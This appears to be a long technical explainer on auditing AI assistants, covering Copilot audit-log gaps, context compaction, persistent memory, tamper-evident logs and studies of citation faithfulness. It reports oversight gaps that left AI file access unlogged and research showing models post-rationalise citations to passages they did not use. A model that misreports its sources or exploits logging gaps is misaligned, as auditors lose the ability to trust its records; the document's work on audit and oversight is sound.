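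*Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Office 365 IT Pros, 2025) reports that the log still contained an event for the conversation, but without the file's name. An auditor could see that an employee had used Copilot but not which file Copilot had read. The flaw removed evidence but didn't give anyone access to forbidden files, since Copilot can read only what the signed-in user can read. As an example of when that evidence would matter, Korman describes an employee who collects company documents before leaving to start a competitor.

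Korman reported the problem at once. By 10 July, Copilot's behaviour had already changed, and on 2 August Microsoft told him that the full fix would arrive on 17 August and that he could publish a day later. heise's *AI assistant* reports that Michael Bargury, a founder of an AI start-up, had already described the same logging errors at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024. A company that used Copilot before the fix may therefore have log gaps going back a year or more.

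Microsoft told Korman on 14 August that it did not plan to inform customers. It also declined to issue a CVE, the public identifier the security industry uses to track a flaw. It first explained that it issues CVEs when customers have to act to protect themselves, whereas this fix would reach them automatically. Korman replied that this contradicted Microsoft's published policy. Microsoft then told him it had rated the flaw "important" rather than "critical", which put it below the threshold for a CVE. Korman accepts that this follows the policy, but he thinks the policy is wrong.

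An automatic fix repairs future log entries but leaves old ones incomplete, so customers still needed to know that a file name missing from an older log doesn't mean the file wasn't accessed. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, mentions no specific harm. That is only mildly reassuring, because anyone who misused the flaw would have left less evidence.

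Most public information about Microsoft's handling comes from Korman, whose post is the only report attached to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218*. There is some independent evidence that the fix works. Office 365 IT Pros asked Copilot to find a document and summarise it without a link or reference, and the audit record listed the files Copilot had reviewed.

The trigger suggests that the gap may have arisen because Copilot's software took its list of files from the links in the answer instead of from the text that went into the prompt. If so, the log recorded what Copilot cited, and an auditor would be wrong to treat it as a record of what text the model received. A builder can avoid this by writing the log entry when text enters the prompt. Comparing full prompts with the log for a sample of questions, as described earlier, would also have exposed the gap, but only Microsoft could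 have done this.

A second gap opened within weeks, in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building custom agents. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that, from at least 29 August to 25 September 2025, the tool did not log certain administrative actions, including changes to an agent's sharing, authentication and logging settings. Microsoft fixed the problem by 5 October, but by March 2026 two of the four event types that the researchers had reported were again missing some of the time. One successful test after a fix is therefore weak evidence that the log will still be complete six months later.

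### What Microsoft keeps, and where

Even a Copilot log without gaps records less than the retrieval log that Darapaneni and colleagues specified. According to Microsoft's documentation, the Copilot log records an identifier, address, name and sensitivity label for each file, email or other resource. It also records the action (such as "read"), whether the action succeeded, and whether the resource is suspected of containing malicious instructions. Other fields record the model's name and version and whether Copilot searched the web.

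| What an auditor may want | Where Microsoft's documentation puts it |
|---|---|
| User, time and application | Audit log |
| Names of the files Copilot read | Audit log |
| Model name and version | Audit log |
| The user's question and Copilot's answer | Hidden folder in the user's mailbox |
| Passages that the model received from each file | Not among the listed log fields |
| Search query, ranks and scores | Not among the listed log fields |
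| Version of each file | Not among the listed log fields |

If the insurer used Copilot for the fence question, the log might contain "Home policy wording.docx, read". Suppose that file has 30,000 words, or 300 passages. The log would narrow the search from 7,500 passages to 300, but it wouldn't show whether Copilot had read the March edition or the one that replaced it.

In *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery* (2026), davidrobbins, who writes for Microsoft, explains that the audit log contains no prompt or response text. To read the conversation, investigators have to search the user's mailbox with eDiscovery, Microsoft's tool for legal searches. They can also export the files that a conversation refers to. For agents built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft says only that a separate Microsoft tool "attempts to retrieve the chat text" that belongs to a logged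 event.

Microsoft also uses "prompt" more narrowly than an auditor needs. According to Microsoft's retention page, the stored prompt includes the text the user typed or a ready-made prompt the user selected. The model also received text that Copilot added from the files. The mailbox copy of the fence conversation would contain the claims handler's one-line prompt and the answer, so an investigator would have to work out the rest from the log and the files.

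The records also expire at different times. Audit data lasts 180 days, or 365 with a more expensive licence, according to Topedia's *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview*, a blog post about the log's entries for agent management. The insurer, as Microsoft's customer, decides how long to keep conversations. If it deletes them after 30 days and a policyholder disputes an answer four months later, the log may still show which file Copilot read, but nobody can look up the question or the answer. A legal hold on the mailbox suspends deletion if someone places it before the text is gone.

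### Repeating an old search

When a log contains only names and identifiers, the auditor may try to recover the text by running the search again. If the insurer's search took place in March and the dispute arises in September, this works only when the archive, its division into passages, the embedding model, the ranking settings and the handler's access rights have not changed since March.

Editing a single document can change the results of a repeated search. The edited passage gets a new embedding, so its rank may change. Later passages in the document can change too. If an editor adds 30 words to the first page and the software cuts a new passage every 100 words, every later boundary moves, and passage 12 then starts with the last 30 words of the old passage 11. Wang and Tallent found that switching to a new embedding model changes the results even more.

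The insurer can find out what the model received without repeating the search if it keeps the text of the five passages. That takes about 3 kilobytes per question, or 3 gigabytes for a million questions. It also needs the old index if it wants to know what the search missed, such as an exclusion ranked sixth.

Old copies of a small archive's index take little storage. With embeddings of 1,024 four-byte numbers, an index of 7,500 passages takes about 31 megabytes, and ten years of weekly copies take 16 gigabytes. At the same size per passage, one index of the 21 million Wikipedia passages that Lewis and colleagues used takes 86 gigabytes, so weekly copies become expensive. An operator with an index that large could store only the embeddings that changed since the last copy, but switching to a new embedding model would change all of them.

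Versioning protects a record against ordinary change. It doesn't show that nobody rewrote the record after a complaint. Nakrani's library addresses this with a hash chain, in which the hash of each log entry also depends on the hash of the entry before it:

$$h_i = H(i,\ e_i,\ h_{i-1})$$

Here $e_i$ is the content of entry *i*, and *H* is the function that computes the fingerprint. If someone edits entry 40, its fingerprint changes and no longer matches the copy stored in entry 41. Nakrani edited, reordered, deleted or inserted entries in 2,000 trials, and the check detected every change. Checking a chain of 100,000 entries took 1.2 seconds.

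A person who controls the storage can defeat this by recomputing every hash after the altered entry. To prevent that, the operator has to deposit the latest hash with an outside party periodically, which Nakrani leaves for future work. For confidential documents, the library can store a hash without the text. The insurer can then prove that a particular file is the one the model read, but only if it still has the file, because no one can recover the text from the hash.

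A hash chain would not have helped Copilot's customers, because it detects changes made after an entry is written, and their entries were incomplete from the start.

### The stored prompt

Under design B, the insurer's record is complete because its own software assembles the prompt. A company that buys a finished assistant can record less of the prompt. According to Microsoft, the model in the consumer version of Copilot receives recent conversation history and a system message along with the user's words. The system message is a set of standing instructions that Microsoft wrote to align answers with its principles. A customer who saves everything users type still lacks those instructions, which can affect an answer as much as a document can.

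Someone also has to store the prompt, and it may be unclear who. OpenAI's guide to compaction describes two ways to continue a conversation through its API. The customer's software can send the whole conversation so far with every request, so the customer has a copy at least while the session lasts. Or it can send only the newest message with an identifier for the previous response, and OpenAI supplies the rest from its own storage. A customer who uses the second method and saves nothing depends on OpenAI for the record.

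Some customers have zero-data-retention contracts, often for privacy, under which the provider does not keep their prompts and answers. If the insurer has such a contract and its own copy is missing, the provider can't supply one later.

Stored prompts can take up too much space when an agent works in many steps, because the model usually receives the whole accumulated context again at each step. Suppose an agent adds 5,000 tokens per step for 100 steps. Its last prompt contains 500,000 tokens, but the 100 prompts together contain about 25 million. Saving every prompt in full stores the same text about 50 times on average, using roughly 110 megabytes for 2 megabytes of distinct text. Builders can avoid this by storing each message once and recording which messages each prompt contained. This record is just as complete, unless compaction has changed the context.

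### Compaction step by step

In *KVMEM* (2026), Chai, Wang and colleagues note that a coding agent can fill even a 200,000-token window in realistic work, and an agent that handles a complicated insurance claim could do the same. With OpenAI's automatic version, compaction then goes as follows:

1. The developer sets a threshold. The examples in OpenAI's guide use 200,000 tokens.
2. When the context passes the threshold, OpenAI's server condenses it into a compaction item, which carries forward what the server treats as the important state and reasoning in fewer tokens.
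3. The server encrypts the item, sends it to the developer's software, removes older context and lets the model continue.
4. For later requests, the developer's software may drop everything that came before the latest compaction item. OpenAI suggests this to keep requests small and fast.
5. If the context fills again, the server makes a new item, and the software may drop the old one along with the messages that followed it.

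The item can therefore replace all earlier user messages, model answers, tool calls and tool results. When developers request compaction through a separate endpoint, OpenAI returns a complete new context, which can include some earlier items unchanged. OpenAI tells developers to pass this context on without removing anything. Under automatic compaction, the encrypted item also contains the definitions of any tools the developer added during the conversation, so an auditor can't tell from the item alone which search tools the model had.

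OpenAI describes the item as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable", so an auditor can't rely on the simplest test of exposure, which is to read the stored prompt. Suppose the agent read an amendment about fences in the first hour and wrote a letter to the customer in the third, after compaction. The prompt for the letter contains the encrypted compaction item and some recent messages. The model wasn't directly exposed to the amendment when it wrote the letter, but the amendment may still have shaped the letter through the compaction item. A record of exposure will miss this route unless it includes the prompts from before compaction.

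Other products write the summary in ordinary language. Chai and colleagues describe the common method, in which the software asks a model to read the session and write a handover note on progress, decisions, constraints and next steps. Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, works this way, and its published source code includes the summarising instructions. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also has a readable compaction prompt in its source code, so the same company can offer both kinds of summary.

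An auditor can compare a readable note with the original session and see what is missing. To find out what an encrypted item preserved, engineers have to test the model's behaviour, for example by asking it about the amendment. Even a correct answer would be hard to interpret, because the model might have been trained on the rule.

### What summaries lose

The survey *Always-On Agents* warns that a summary may do well in recall tests while silently dropping the attributions that an audit needs. For example, the note "storm cover excludes fences" would read the same whether it came from the policy, a staff bulletin or the model's own guess.

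Summaries can also lose the record of who said something. *Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, October 2026) showed that summaries in several popular coding agents can attribute a document's statement to the user. Agents that store the speaker of each message in a separate field did not make this error in the same tests. In the insurer's case, an auditor might read that the claims handler had confirmed cover for fences when the sentence came from a customer leaflet. The auditor would then question the wrong person and leave the leaflet in the archive.

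Dabirsiaghi also tested a remedy in which software compares everything the summary attributes to the user with the messages the user wrote, and relabels whatever it can't match. This caught 77% of the false attributions and wrongly relabelled 2% of the legitimate content. It works only while the original messages still exist.

Chai and colleagues give a more general argument that summaries lose information. Let *H* be the full history of a session and *C(H)* its summary. Because the summary leaves things out, two different histories can produce the same one:

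$$C(H_1)=C(H_2), \qquad H_1\neq H_2$$

If two different histories produce the same summary, and the correct answer to a later question depends on how they differ, a model that has only the summary cannot answer correctly in both cases. Suppose an agent read an amendment covering fences less than five years old in one session but not in another, and both summaries read "Storm section excludes fences; the handler wants a letter declining the claim." If the handler then mentions that the fence is three years old, the model has the same information in both sessions.

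The argument applies to auditors too. An auditor who has only the summary can't tell whether the model overlooked the amendment, dropped it during compaction or never opened it, and each of these problems needs a different fix.

Some different histories must share a summary, because with a vocabulary of *V* tokens there are $V^{200{,}000}$ possible histories of 200,000 tokens and only $V^{2{,}000}$ possible summaries of 2,000. But most of those histories would be gibberish, and two real sessions with the same summary may differ only in trivial ways. Experiments are needed to find out how often compaction removes something important. Chai and colleagues built a system that can bring back earlier parts of a session, and it raised the success rate on a test of long programming tasks from 43.8% with compaction alone to 48.4%. That gain is modest, and the test measured task success rather than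 how well a session could be audited. The result fits the view that summaries sometimes omit information an agent later needs, which can't be known when the summary is written.

### Storing the full history outside the window

Software can shorten the context a model receives and still save everything it removed. The operator then has two records, the short context that the model worked from and the full history it was made from.

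In *TrajectoryDB*, Zheng and Yang (2027) propose a database for storing an agent's trajectory, which is their term for the full record of its work. A trajectory contains the messages sent to the model, the model's responses, the tool calls and their results. One reason they give for storing it is that an agent can break a rule because compaction removed the message stating it. To diagnose that failure, an investigator has to rebuild the context from before compaction and find out which compaction removed the message.

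With such a store, an auditor investigating the letter could find the request that produced it, rebuild the prompt and see that the prompt began with a summary. The store lists the messages that the summary replaced, including the amendment. If the summary is readable and doesn't mention the amendment, the auditor knows that the agent lost it during summarization. Engineers can put the amendment back into the prompt and run the request again to see whether the letter changes. If the compaction item is encrypted, the auditor can show that the amendment was available until compaction but can't read the item to check whether it preserved the amendment.

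*TrajectoryDB* is a design proposal. The current agent records that Zheng and Yang describe are much messier, scattered across files, databases and monitoring systems. Some lack a session identifier, so an investigator has to infer from overlapping text which requests belong together. Requests in the same session can be hours or days apart, and a few sessions last for weeks. An operator can have saved every message and still be unable to show what the model received before it wrote a particular letter.

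KVMEM, a system by Chai and colleagues, saves the history as the numerical state that the model computed when it first read each part of the session. When the window is full, the system moves this state to ordinary memory or disk. Before each new step, it selects the stored blocks that seem relevant and returns them to the model. On a laptop, this let a model with a 256,000-token window work with a history of up to a million tokens. The stored state isn't readable text, so an auditor would need the original messages too. The system also brings back a selection step, and if it logged the blocks it chose, the auditor would have something like design A's list of passages, drawn from the session instead of the archive.

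### Memory that outlasts the conversation

Some agents save notes from one session to use in later ones. A note such as "this customer's fence is covered" may affect an answer months later, after the operator has deleted the conversation the note came from.

Copilot has a memory of this kind, which Microsoft handles differently from conversations. According to davidrobbins, Copilot's memories are in a hidden part of the user's mailbox, and neither retention policies nor legal holds apply to them. A user can therefore delete a memory that investigators need. If a user instead deletes a conversation, the memory drawn from it remains, so an auditor may find a note that influenced an answer but no record of its source.

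*Always-On Agents* sets out what a system would have to record to make its memory auditable. Each note needs links back to its source, including any summaries in between. Each action needs links to the notes that justified it, so that someone can find the decisions a note affected if it turns out to be wrong. Deletion has to follow the same links, or a fact that a customer asked the insurer to erase may survive in an earlier summary.

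Researchers have paid much less attention to auditing memories than to retrieving them. Of the 435 works in the survey, 269 touch on retrieval, 88 on auditing and 27 on rollback, which means undoing the effects of a bad memory. The survey is not presented as covering the whole field, and its counts indicate where research effort goes, not how many products can audit their memory.

### How a larger window can help

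A larger context window has an advantage in long sessions because it postpones compaction. An agent that adds 5,000 tokens per step reaches a 200,000-token threshold after 40 steps and a 900,000-token threshold after 180. A session of 100 steps would therefore go through at least one compaction with the lower threshold and none with the higher. Without compaction, the final prompt still contains every document in its original words and shows who sent each message.

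The operator gets this benefit only by using the space. Long prompts cost more and can reduce accuracy, so many operators will set the threshold well below the window's limit.

Retrieval also postpones compaction because it adds less text. Five passages take up roughly 600 to 800 tokens, so an agent could run more than 200 searches before the results alone filled a 200,000-token window. Four or five complete policy wordings of 30,000 words each would fill the same space. The record is therefore worst when an agent opens whole documents in a small window and saves only its summaries.

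## Whether citations show which sources a model used

Citations could give an auditor of design B a short list of passages to check. If the assistant answers the fence question from 7,500 passages and cites two of them, the auditor can start with those two, without a retrieval log or any reruns. But this works only if the cited passages are the ones that shaped the answer. Experiments since 2024 show that a citation can point to real text that supports the statement and still not be good evidence of where the answer came from.

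### How systems produce citations

The simplest way to add citations is to write the answer first and search for sources afterwards. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) point out in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that such citations can't reflect how the model reached its answer, because the search for them starts after the answer is finished. The same is true when the model had retrieved passages in its prompt but a second search supplies the citations.

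Many systems instead have the model write citations along with the answer. Developers number the passages in the prompt and instruct the model to mark each sentence with the number of its source. They can also train models to cite better. *FineRef* (2026), for example, trains a model to draft a cited answer, then find and correct citation errors. It treats a citation as correct if the cited passages entail the sentence, so a passage can pass even if the model never used it.

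Some AI companies build citations into their products. Anthropic's *Citations* describes a feature in which software splits each document into sentences, the model outputs its citations in a fixed format, and the software converts each citation into the exact words cited and their location, such as a page number. An earlier version of the page called citations "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". The current version doesn't have that wording, but an Anthropic tutorial says the feature will not return citations to documents or locations that the developer didn't supply.

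A valid pointer proves that the cited text was in the prompt, and it rules out invented sources and misquotations. It doesn't prove that the text supports the statement or influenced it. In the fence answer, for example, a valid pointer could link the false exception about storms to the clause about falling trees. The feature also doesn't guarantee a citation for every statement. Anthropic advises developers who extract particular facts from a document to check that each fact has a value and at least one citation, because the software guarantees neither.

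The feature works on both retrieved passages and whole documents, so the insurer could use it with either design. Other companies' tools return different records. Google's search tool returns the queries the model ran and links each web citation to a part of the answer. According to OpenAI's *File search*, its tool returns references to the cited files but leaves out the search results unless the developer requests them. An operator who keeps that default and saves only the response will have a record of what the model cited but not of what else it received, as may have happened with Copilot's log.

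### Correct citations and faithful ones

Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement. They call it faithful if it meets three conditions:

- The document was among those the model received.
- The document supports the statement.
- The document had a causal effect on the statement.

A faithful citation therefore combines exposure, support and influence. Most evaluations test only support. Wallat and colleagues focus mainly on a failure called post-rationalisation, in which a model answers from its weights and then attaches a passage that agrees. If the assistant cites the storm exclusion for its "no", the citation is correct but post-rationalised, because the model gives the same answer without the clause.

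Under this definition, citing the falling-tree clause for the false exception is unfaithful because the clause doesn't support the statement, yet it would be the most useful citation for an auditor. Support and influence are therefore worth scoring separately. *ProvenAI* (2026) does roughly this. It separately scores whether the answer is right, whether the citations match the expected sources, and whether removing a source changes the answer or its citations.

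### The planting test

If a citation is faithful, adding irrelevant text to the prompt shouldn't change it as long as the answer stays the same. Wallat and colleagues turned this into a test. They used Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere had trained to answer from documents, and questions that real users had asked and Wikipedia could answer. The test had four steps:

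1. The model answered a question from five retrieved passages and cited them.
2. The researchers took a short cited statement, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of another passage.
3. They ran the model again with the altered passage in the prompt.
4. They checked whether the model now cited the altered passage for that statement.

A bare phrase at the end of an unrelated passage is not evidence of which penguin is the biggest, so a model that cites the passage is presumably matching words. The original statement reappeared in 63% to 70% of the new answers. In those answers, the model cited the altered passage 12% of the time when it was a random passage, 57% when the model had earlier judged it relevant without citing it, and 55% when the model had earlier cited it for something else.

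These figures have no baseline, because nobody had counted how often the model would cite the same passages with nothing planted in them. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with that control and subtracted one rate from the other:

$$\text{attributable rate}=P(\text{cite}\mid\text{planted})-P(\text{cite}\mid\text{control})$$

The researchers used a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and about 500 questions from each of four datasets. For each question, the model received five fixed passages and had to end every sentence with exactly one citation. The researchers then copied four consecutive words from a sentence of the answer into a passage that the model hadn't cited for that sentence.

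One question was who plays the Joker in the film *The Dark Knight*. The model answered Heath Ledger and cited a passage from the article about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon and ran the model again. It gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

The researchers also planted words copied from one sentence of an answer in passages that the answer already cited for another sentence. The new answer cited 79% to 90% of those passages. This does not by itself show post-rationalisation, because the researchers had chosen passages that the model cited anyway, and the figure without the planted words was 100%. When they counted only citations attached to the sentence they had copied from, the rate attributable to the planted words was 11% to 20%.

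The main version of the test uses retrieved passages that the model hadn't cited. Its control rate is zero because removing the four words restores the original prompt, and the model was set to give the same answer to the same prompt every time. The model cited random passages from other questions in only 0.2% of cases when nothing was planted in them.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model using reinforcement learning, which rewarded the agents mainly for correct final answers. The table gives the percentage of cited sentences whose citation moved to the altered passage.

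| Dataset | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

None of the agents was reliably better than the original model. The only statistically significant difference was that R-Search did 3 points worse on RAGTruth. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 7 points, so it could easily have missed a smaller improvement. One would expect no improvement, since the agents' training did not penalize wrong citations. The agents may cite differently when they choose their own sources, because their developers had trained them to search in several steps, while the test gave them fixed passages and asked for a single answer.

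The gap between 57% and 14% is hard to explain fully. Wallat and colleagues counted only answers in which the original statement reappeared. Khan and Bhuyan counted every sentence, although the copied words reappeared in only 60% to 74% of answers even with nothing planted. Counting only the answers where those words reappeared would raise their 14% to at most about 23%. Command R+ could also cite several passages for one statement, so it may have added some new citations without dropping the old ones. The studies also used different models, and the low rate on RAGTruth shows that the documents or questions matter even for a single model. Neither figure is a good estimate for the insurer's assistant.

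### What a moved citation proves

Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on the Wikipedia questions. The test doesn't quite show this, because a model can take its answer from the right passage and still choose its citation by matching words. Four cases are possible:

| Source of the answer | How the model chooses the citation | Was the first citation faithful? | Could planted words move it? |
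|---|---|---|---|
| The cited passage | By tracking what it used | Yes | No |
| The cited passage | By matching words | Yes | Yes |
| The weights | By matching words | No | Yes |
| The weights | By matching meaning | No | No |

In the second case, the first citation meets all three of Wallat and colleagues' conditions, even though the model would have cited a different passage if the words had been elsewhere. In the fourth, the model never used the passage, but it finds support well enough that four stray words don't change its citation. The test therefore counts some faithful citations as unfaithful and misses some unfaithful ones. A more capable model might score better simply because it moved from the third case to the fourth.

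Khan and Bhuyan raise another objection themselves. They had instructed the model to answer only from the passages, and the altered passage contained words from the answer, so citing it could count as following the instruction. They didn't check a sample of cases by hand to see how often this explanation fits. It seems more plausible for the Joker question, where the cartoon summary now mentions both the Joker and Heath Ledger, than for a random article with only "Emperor penguin" added. Wallat and colleagues also acknowledge that their test assumes the added text doesn't change how the model produces its answer, which they couldn't verify without examining the model's internal state.

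The test does show that the wording of the passages can determine which one the model cites. An auditor who sees a citation to the storm exclusion can't tell whether the model used that clause or cited it only because it contains the word "fence". To find out, engineers have to change the cited text and see whether the answer changes. *Cited but Unused* (2026) does this by replacing a value in the passages with a false one.

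### Evidence from inside the model

Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the mechanism behind citations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model whose internal computations researchers can inspect. They asked it each simple factual question twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They told the model to cite the document if it was relevant and otherwise to answer from memory without a citation.

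They then used activation patching, which copies part of the model's internal state from one run into the other. They measured how strongly the model preferred to start a citation over ending the sentence, and scored each part by how much of the difference between the two runs it accounted for:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{patched}-\text{irrelevant}}{\text{relevant}-\text{irrelevant}}$$

A score of 1 means copying this one part into the run with the irrelevant document fully restored the preference for citing, and a score of 0 means it made no difference.

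The model's internal representation of the question's subject was one influence on whether it cited the document. In "What is the capital of Uganda?", the word "Uganda" carried a signal that the document had also mentioned Uganda. Changing that signal could switch the citation on or off, even with the question's text unchanged. The model's state at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences. Van Dort and Heuss infer that citation may depend on a name-matching process that runs alongside the one that produces the answer.

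This fits the planting results, but Van Dort and Heuss did not map the process that produces the answer, so they can't show that it is separate. Their irrelevant documents were also about other subjects, so a matching name was always a reliable sign of a relevant document. A harder test would use a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital. The main experiments also used one document at a time, so they tested whether the model cites rather than which passage it cites, which matters more to someone auditing a long prompt.

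In *FACTUM*, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) examined longer reports that two small Llama models wrote from up to 15 documents. About 19% of the larger model's citations and 31% of the smaller one's pointed to documents that didn't support the statement. The parts of the model that researchers associate with stored knowledge were more active when the citation was correct, the opposite of what one would expect if the errors came from relying too much on stored knowledge. Dassen and colleagues suggest that the model was checking the documents against what it had learned.

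If so, an auditor can't conclude that a citation is bad just because the model shows signs of using stored knowledge, since a model may use a passage and its memory together. The signals in this study also predict whether a passage supports the answer, not whether it influenced the answer. Measuring them requires access to the model's internal state, which an insurer using a closed model from Anthropic or OpenAI doesn't have.

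### Where research agents go wrong

In agents that write long reports, a citation may pass through several models before it reaches the reader. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, studied three open-source systems of this kind. A searcher finds web pages and extracts or summarises their contents, a researcher writes notes from that material, and an orchestrator directs the work and assembles the final report. The team compared what each agent wrote with what it had received, then traced unsupported statements in the final reports to the agents that introduced them.

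In reports by Nvidia's AI-Q, 58.7% of the statements that needed a citation had one that supported them, compared with 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's reports, 52.6% of those in MS-Agent's and all of those in TrajectoryKit's.

AI-Q's orchestrator made mistakes in 31% of the sentences tested, compared with 71% for the researcher. The number of errors traced to each agent also depends on how many of its sentences reach the report, and many of the researcher's never do. The tracing method starts from the final report and stops at the first agent that made a mistake, so if both agents got the same statement wrong, it attributes the error to the orchestrator.

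About 30% of the AI-Q orchestrator's errors were statements that its inputs didn't support. In the rest, the inputs supported the statement, but the orchestrator had used a note with no source, left out the citation, or cited only some of the sources it needed. Some of MS-Agent's final reports cited the system's internal notes instead of the original documents. An auditor could fix many of these citation errors with the full logs, but not from the report alone.

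Only 3.8% of the extracts that AI-Q's searcher took from single documents had errors, compared with 62% of its summaries of several documents. When the orchestrator received the extracts instead of the researcher's notes, the share of supported statements rose from 64.5% to 69.7% on a larger set of questions. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information had almost the same effect. Each of these scores has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so the gains are uncertain.

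Hirsch and colleagues used another model, GPT-5 mini, to judge the statements, and it agreed with human reviewers on 76% of 50 test sentences. The choice of judge can matter a lot. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran five automatic checkers on the same answers from scientific research systems. The share of citations rated unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18% across the checkers.

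Much of this spread came from strict checkers rejecting good citations. On a set of human-labelled examples, the strictest checker accepted only 25% of the supported citations. When one checker flagged citations as bad, another accepted 60% to 80% of them. Percentages from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies used the same checker, and even a 10-point difference between retrieval and long context could come from the checking.

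Goo and colleagues propose a way to use an imperfect checker. Take *n* citations that humans have judged unsupported, have the checker score each one for support, and sort the scores from lowest to highest. To catch a share $1-\alpha$ of bad citations, flag everything that scores no higher than the *k*th score, where

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

With 99 known bad citations and a target of 90%, *k* is 90, so the threshold is the 90th lowest score. The guarantee holds only if future errors resemble the known ones. Goo and colleagues used easy examples to set a threshold meant to catch 90% of bad citations. It caught only 37% of harder ones, in which the cited passage was on the right topic but didn't support the claim. The falling-tree clause is one of these harder errors.

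### Citations in longer prompts

Giving a model more of each source can improve its citations, at least when the prompt is short. Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, tested a model small enough to run on a laptop. When the prompt included 400 characters of each retrieved source, the sources supported 45% of the model's cited claims. With 1,500 characters, about 250 words, they supported 58%. Chaganti calls this measure faithfulness, but it measures only whether the sources support the claims. The model's window held only 8,192 tokens, so the result is weak evidence about prompts a hundred times as long. Chaganti also cites an earlier study in which moving from selected snippets to full pages made citations worse.

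A model can also misquote more often when it has more to report. *Every Edge Needs a Quote* (2026) describes a system that extracts facts from web pages along with supporting quotations. The model spliced together 6 in 100 quotations from separate pieces of text when it reported one fact at a time, and 15 in 100 when it reported four to seven. Software can catch these errors by searching the original page for the quotation. Answers that draw on many clauses best justify a long prompt, but they also need the most citations.

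Researchers began to study citations in long prompts in earnest in 2024. LongCite trained models to cite individual sentences of long documents, and Hirsch and colleagues still use its prompts for checking citations. L-CiteEval, a benchmark from the same year, tested 11 models on prompts of 8,000 to 48,000 tokens. Adding retrieval improved the citations but slightly lowered the quality of the answers. This is some evidence for retrieval, but the models are now two years old, and the scores measured whether the cited passages supported the answers, not whether the models had used them. L-CiteEval interprets poor citations as a sign that models were answering from memory, which doesn't follow, since a model can use one passage and cite another.

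SelfCite (2025) came closer to tying citations to influence by training a model to prefer citing text that made the answer less likely when removed and was enough to produce the answer when kept alone. REFACT (2026) trains a model to restate the facts it needs from a long text before it answers, and rewards it when those facts are sufficient. It reports better citations and better "counterfactual faithfulness", a measure of whether answers follow the source when its facts change. Both methods suggest that developers can train models to cite what they use, if they reward it directly.

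The prompts in L-CiteEval and *MMLongCite* (2025), a benchmark that includes images and video, are much shorter than the insurer's archive. MMLongCite's prompts stop at 128,000 tokens, and reliable citations would help an auditor most in prompts several times that length.

None of these studies compares the faithfulness of citations, as opposed to their correctness, between retrieval and long context on the same questions, but there are reasons to expect a difference. Under design A, the storm exclusion is the only one of the five passages that supports the "no", so if the model took that answer from a passage, it probably took it from the one it cited. Under design B, the staff bulletin also supports the "no", and other documents may repeat it. The model could take the answer from the bulletin but cite the policy, and the citation would still be correct. A prompt of 7,500 passages also contains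 many more stray mentions of storms and fences, which the model could cite because of their wording.

Engineers could measure the difference by asking the same questions under both designs, removing each cited passage and counting how often the answer changes. Under design B, they would also have to remove every other passage that supports the same statement, because duplicates can hide a passage's influence.

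## How to measure which text influenced an answer

A model writes its own citations, so an auditor who doubts one needs a measurement that doesn't depend on them. Engineers can score each passage's influence by changing the prompt and recording how much the answer's probability changes, or by reading the model's internal computations. Two methods can give the same passage very different scores because methods differ in both accuracy and what they measure.

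### What an influence score measures

Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave the task its usual name, context attribution, and a formal definition. Engineers divide the supplied text into sources $s_1,\dots,s_d$, which can be documents, passages, sentences or single words. An ablation vector *v* has a 1 for every source that stays in the prompt and a 0 for every source that the engineers remove. If the fence prompt has five passages and the falling-tree clause comes second, $v=(1,0,1,1,1)$ removes only that clause. The quantity to measure is

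$$f(v)=p(R\mid C_v,Q)$$

where *R* is the original answer, *Q* is the question and $C_v$ is the text that remains. A context attribution method gives each source a score that should reflect how *f* changes when the source goes.

Engineers compute *f* by feeding the original answer back into the model and reading off how likely the model was to write each token. The result is precise but depends on the original wording. Suppose the original answer was "Storm cover does not extend to fences". If removing a passage makes the model more likely to write "The policy excludes fences" instead, *f* falls even though the two answers mean the same. Engineers could have the model write a new answer, but Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, points out that this addresses a different question from scoring the old one.

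Engineers can also score part of an answer. For the false exception, they would measure the probability of "unless the same storm also damages the house", given the question, the remaining passages and the first half of the sentence. A single score for the whole sentence would mix what influenced the "no" with what influenced the exception, and the insurer needs to fix only the exception.

### Two copies of the same fact

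Leave-one-out is the simplest method, and the one with which the insurer's engineers found the falling-tree clause. The score of a source is the drop in probability when they remove it and leave everything else:

$$\text{LOO}_i=f(\text{all sources})-f(\text{all sources except } s_i)$$

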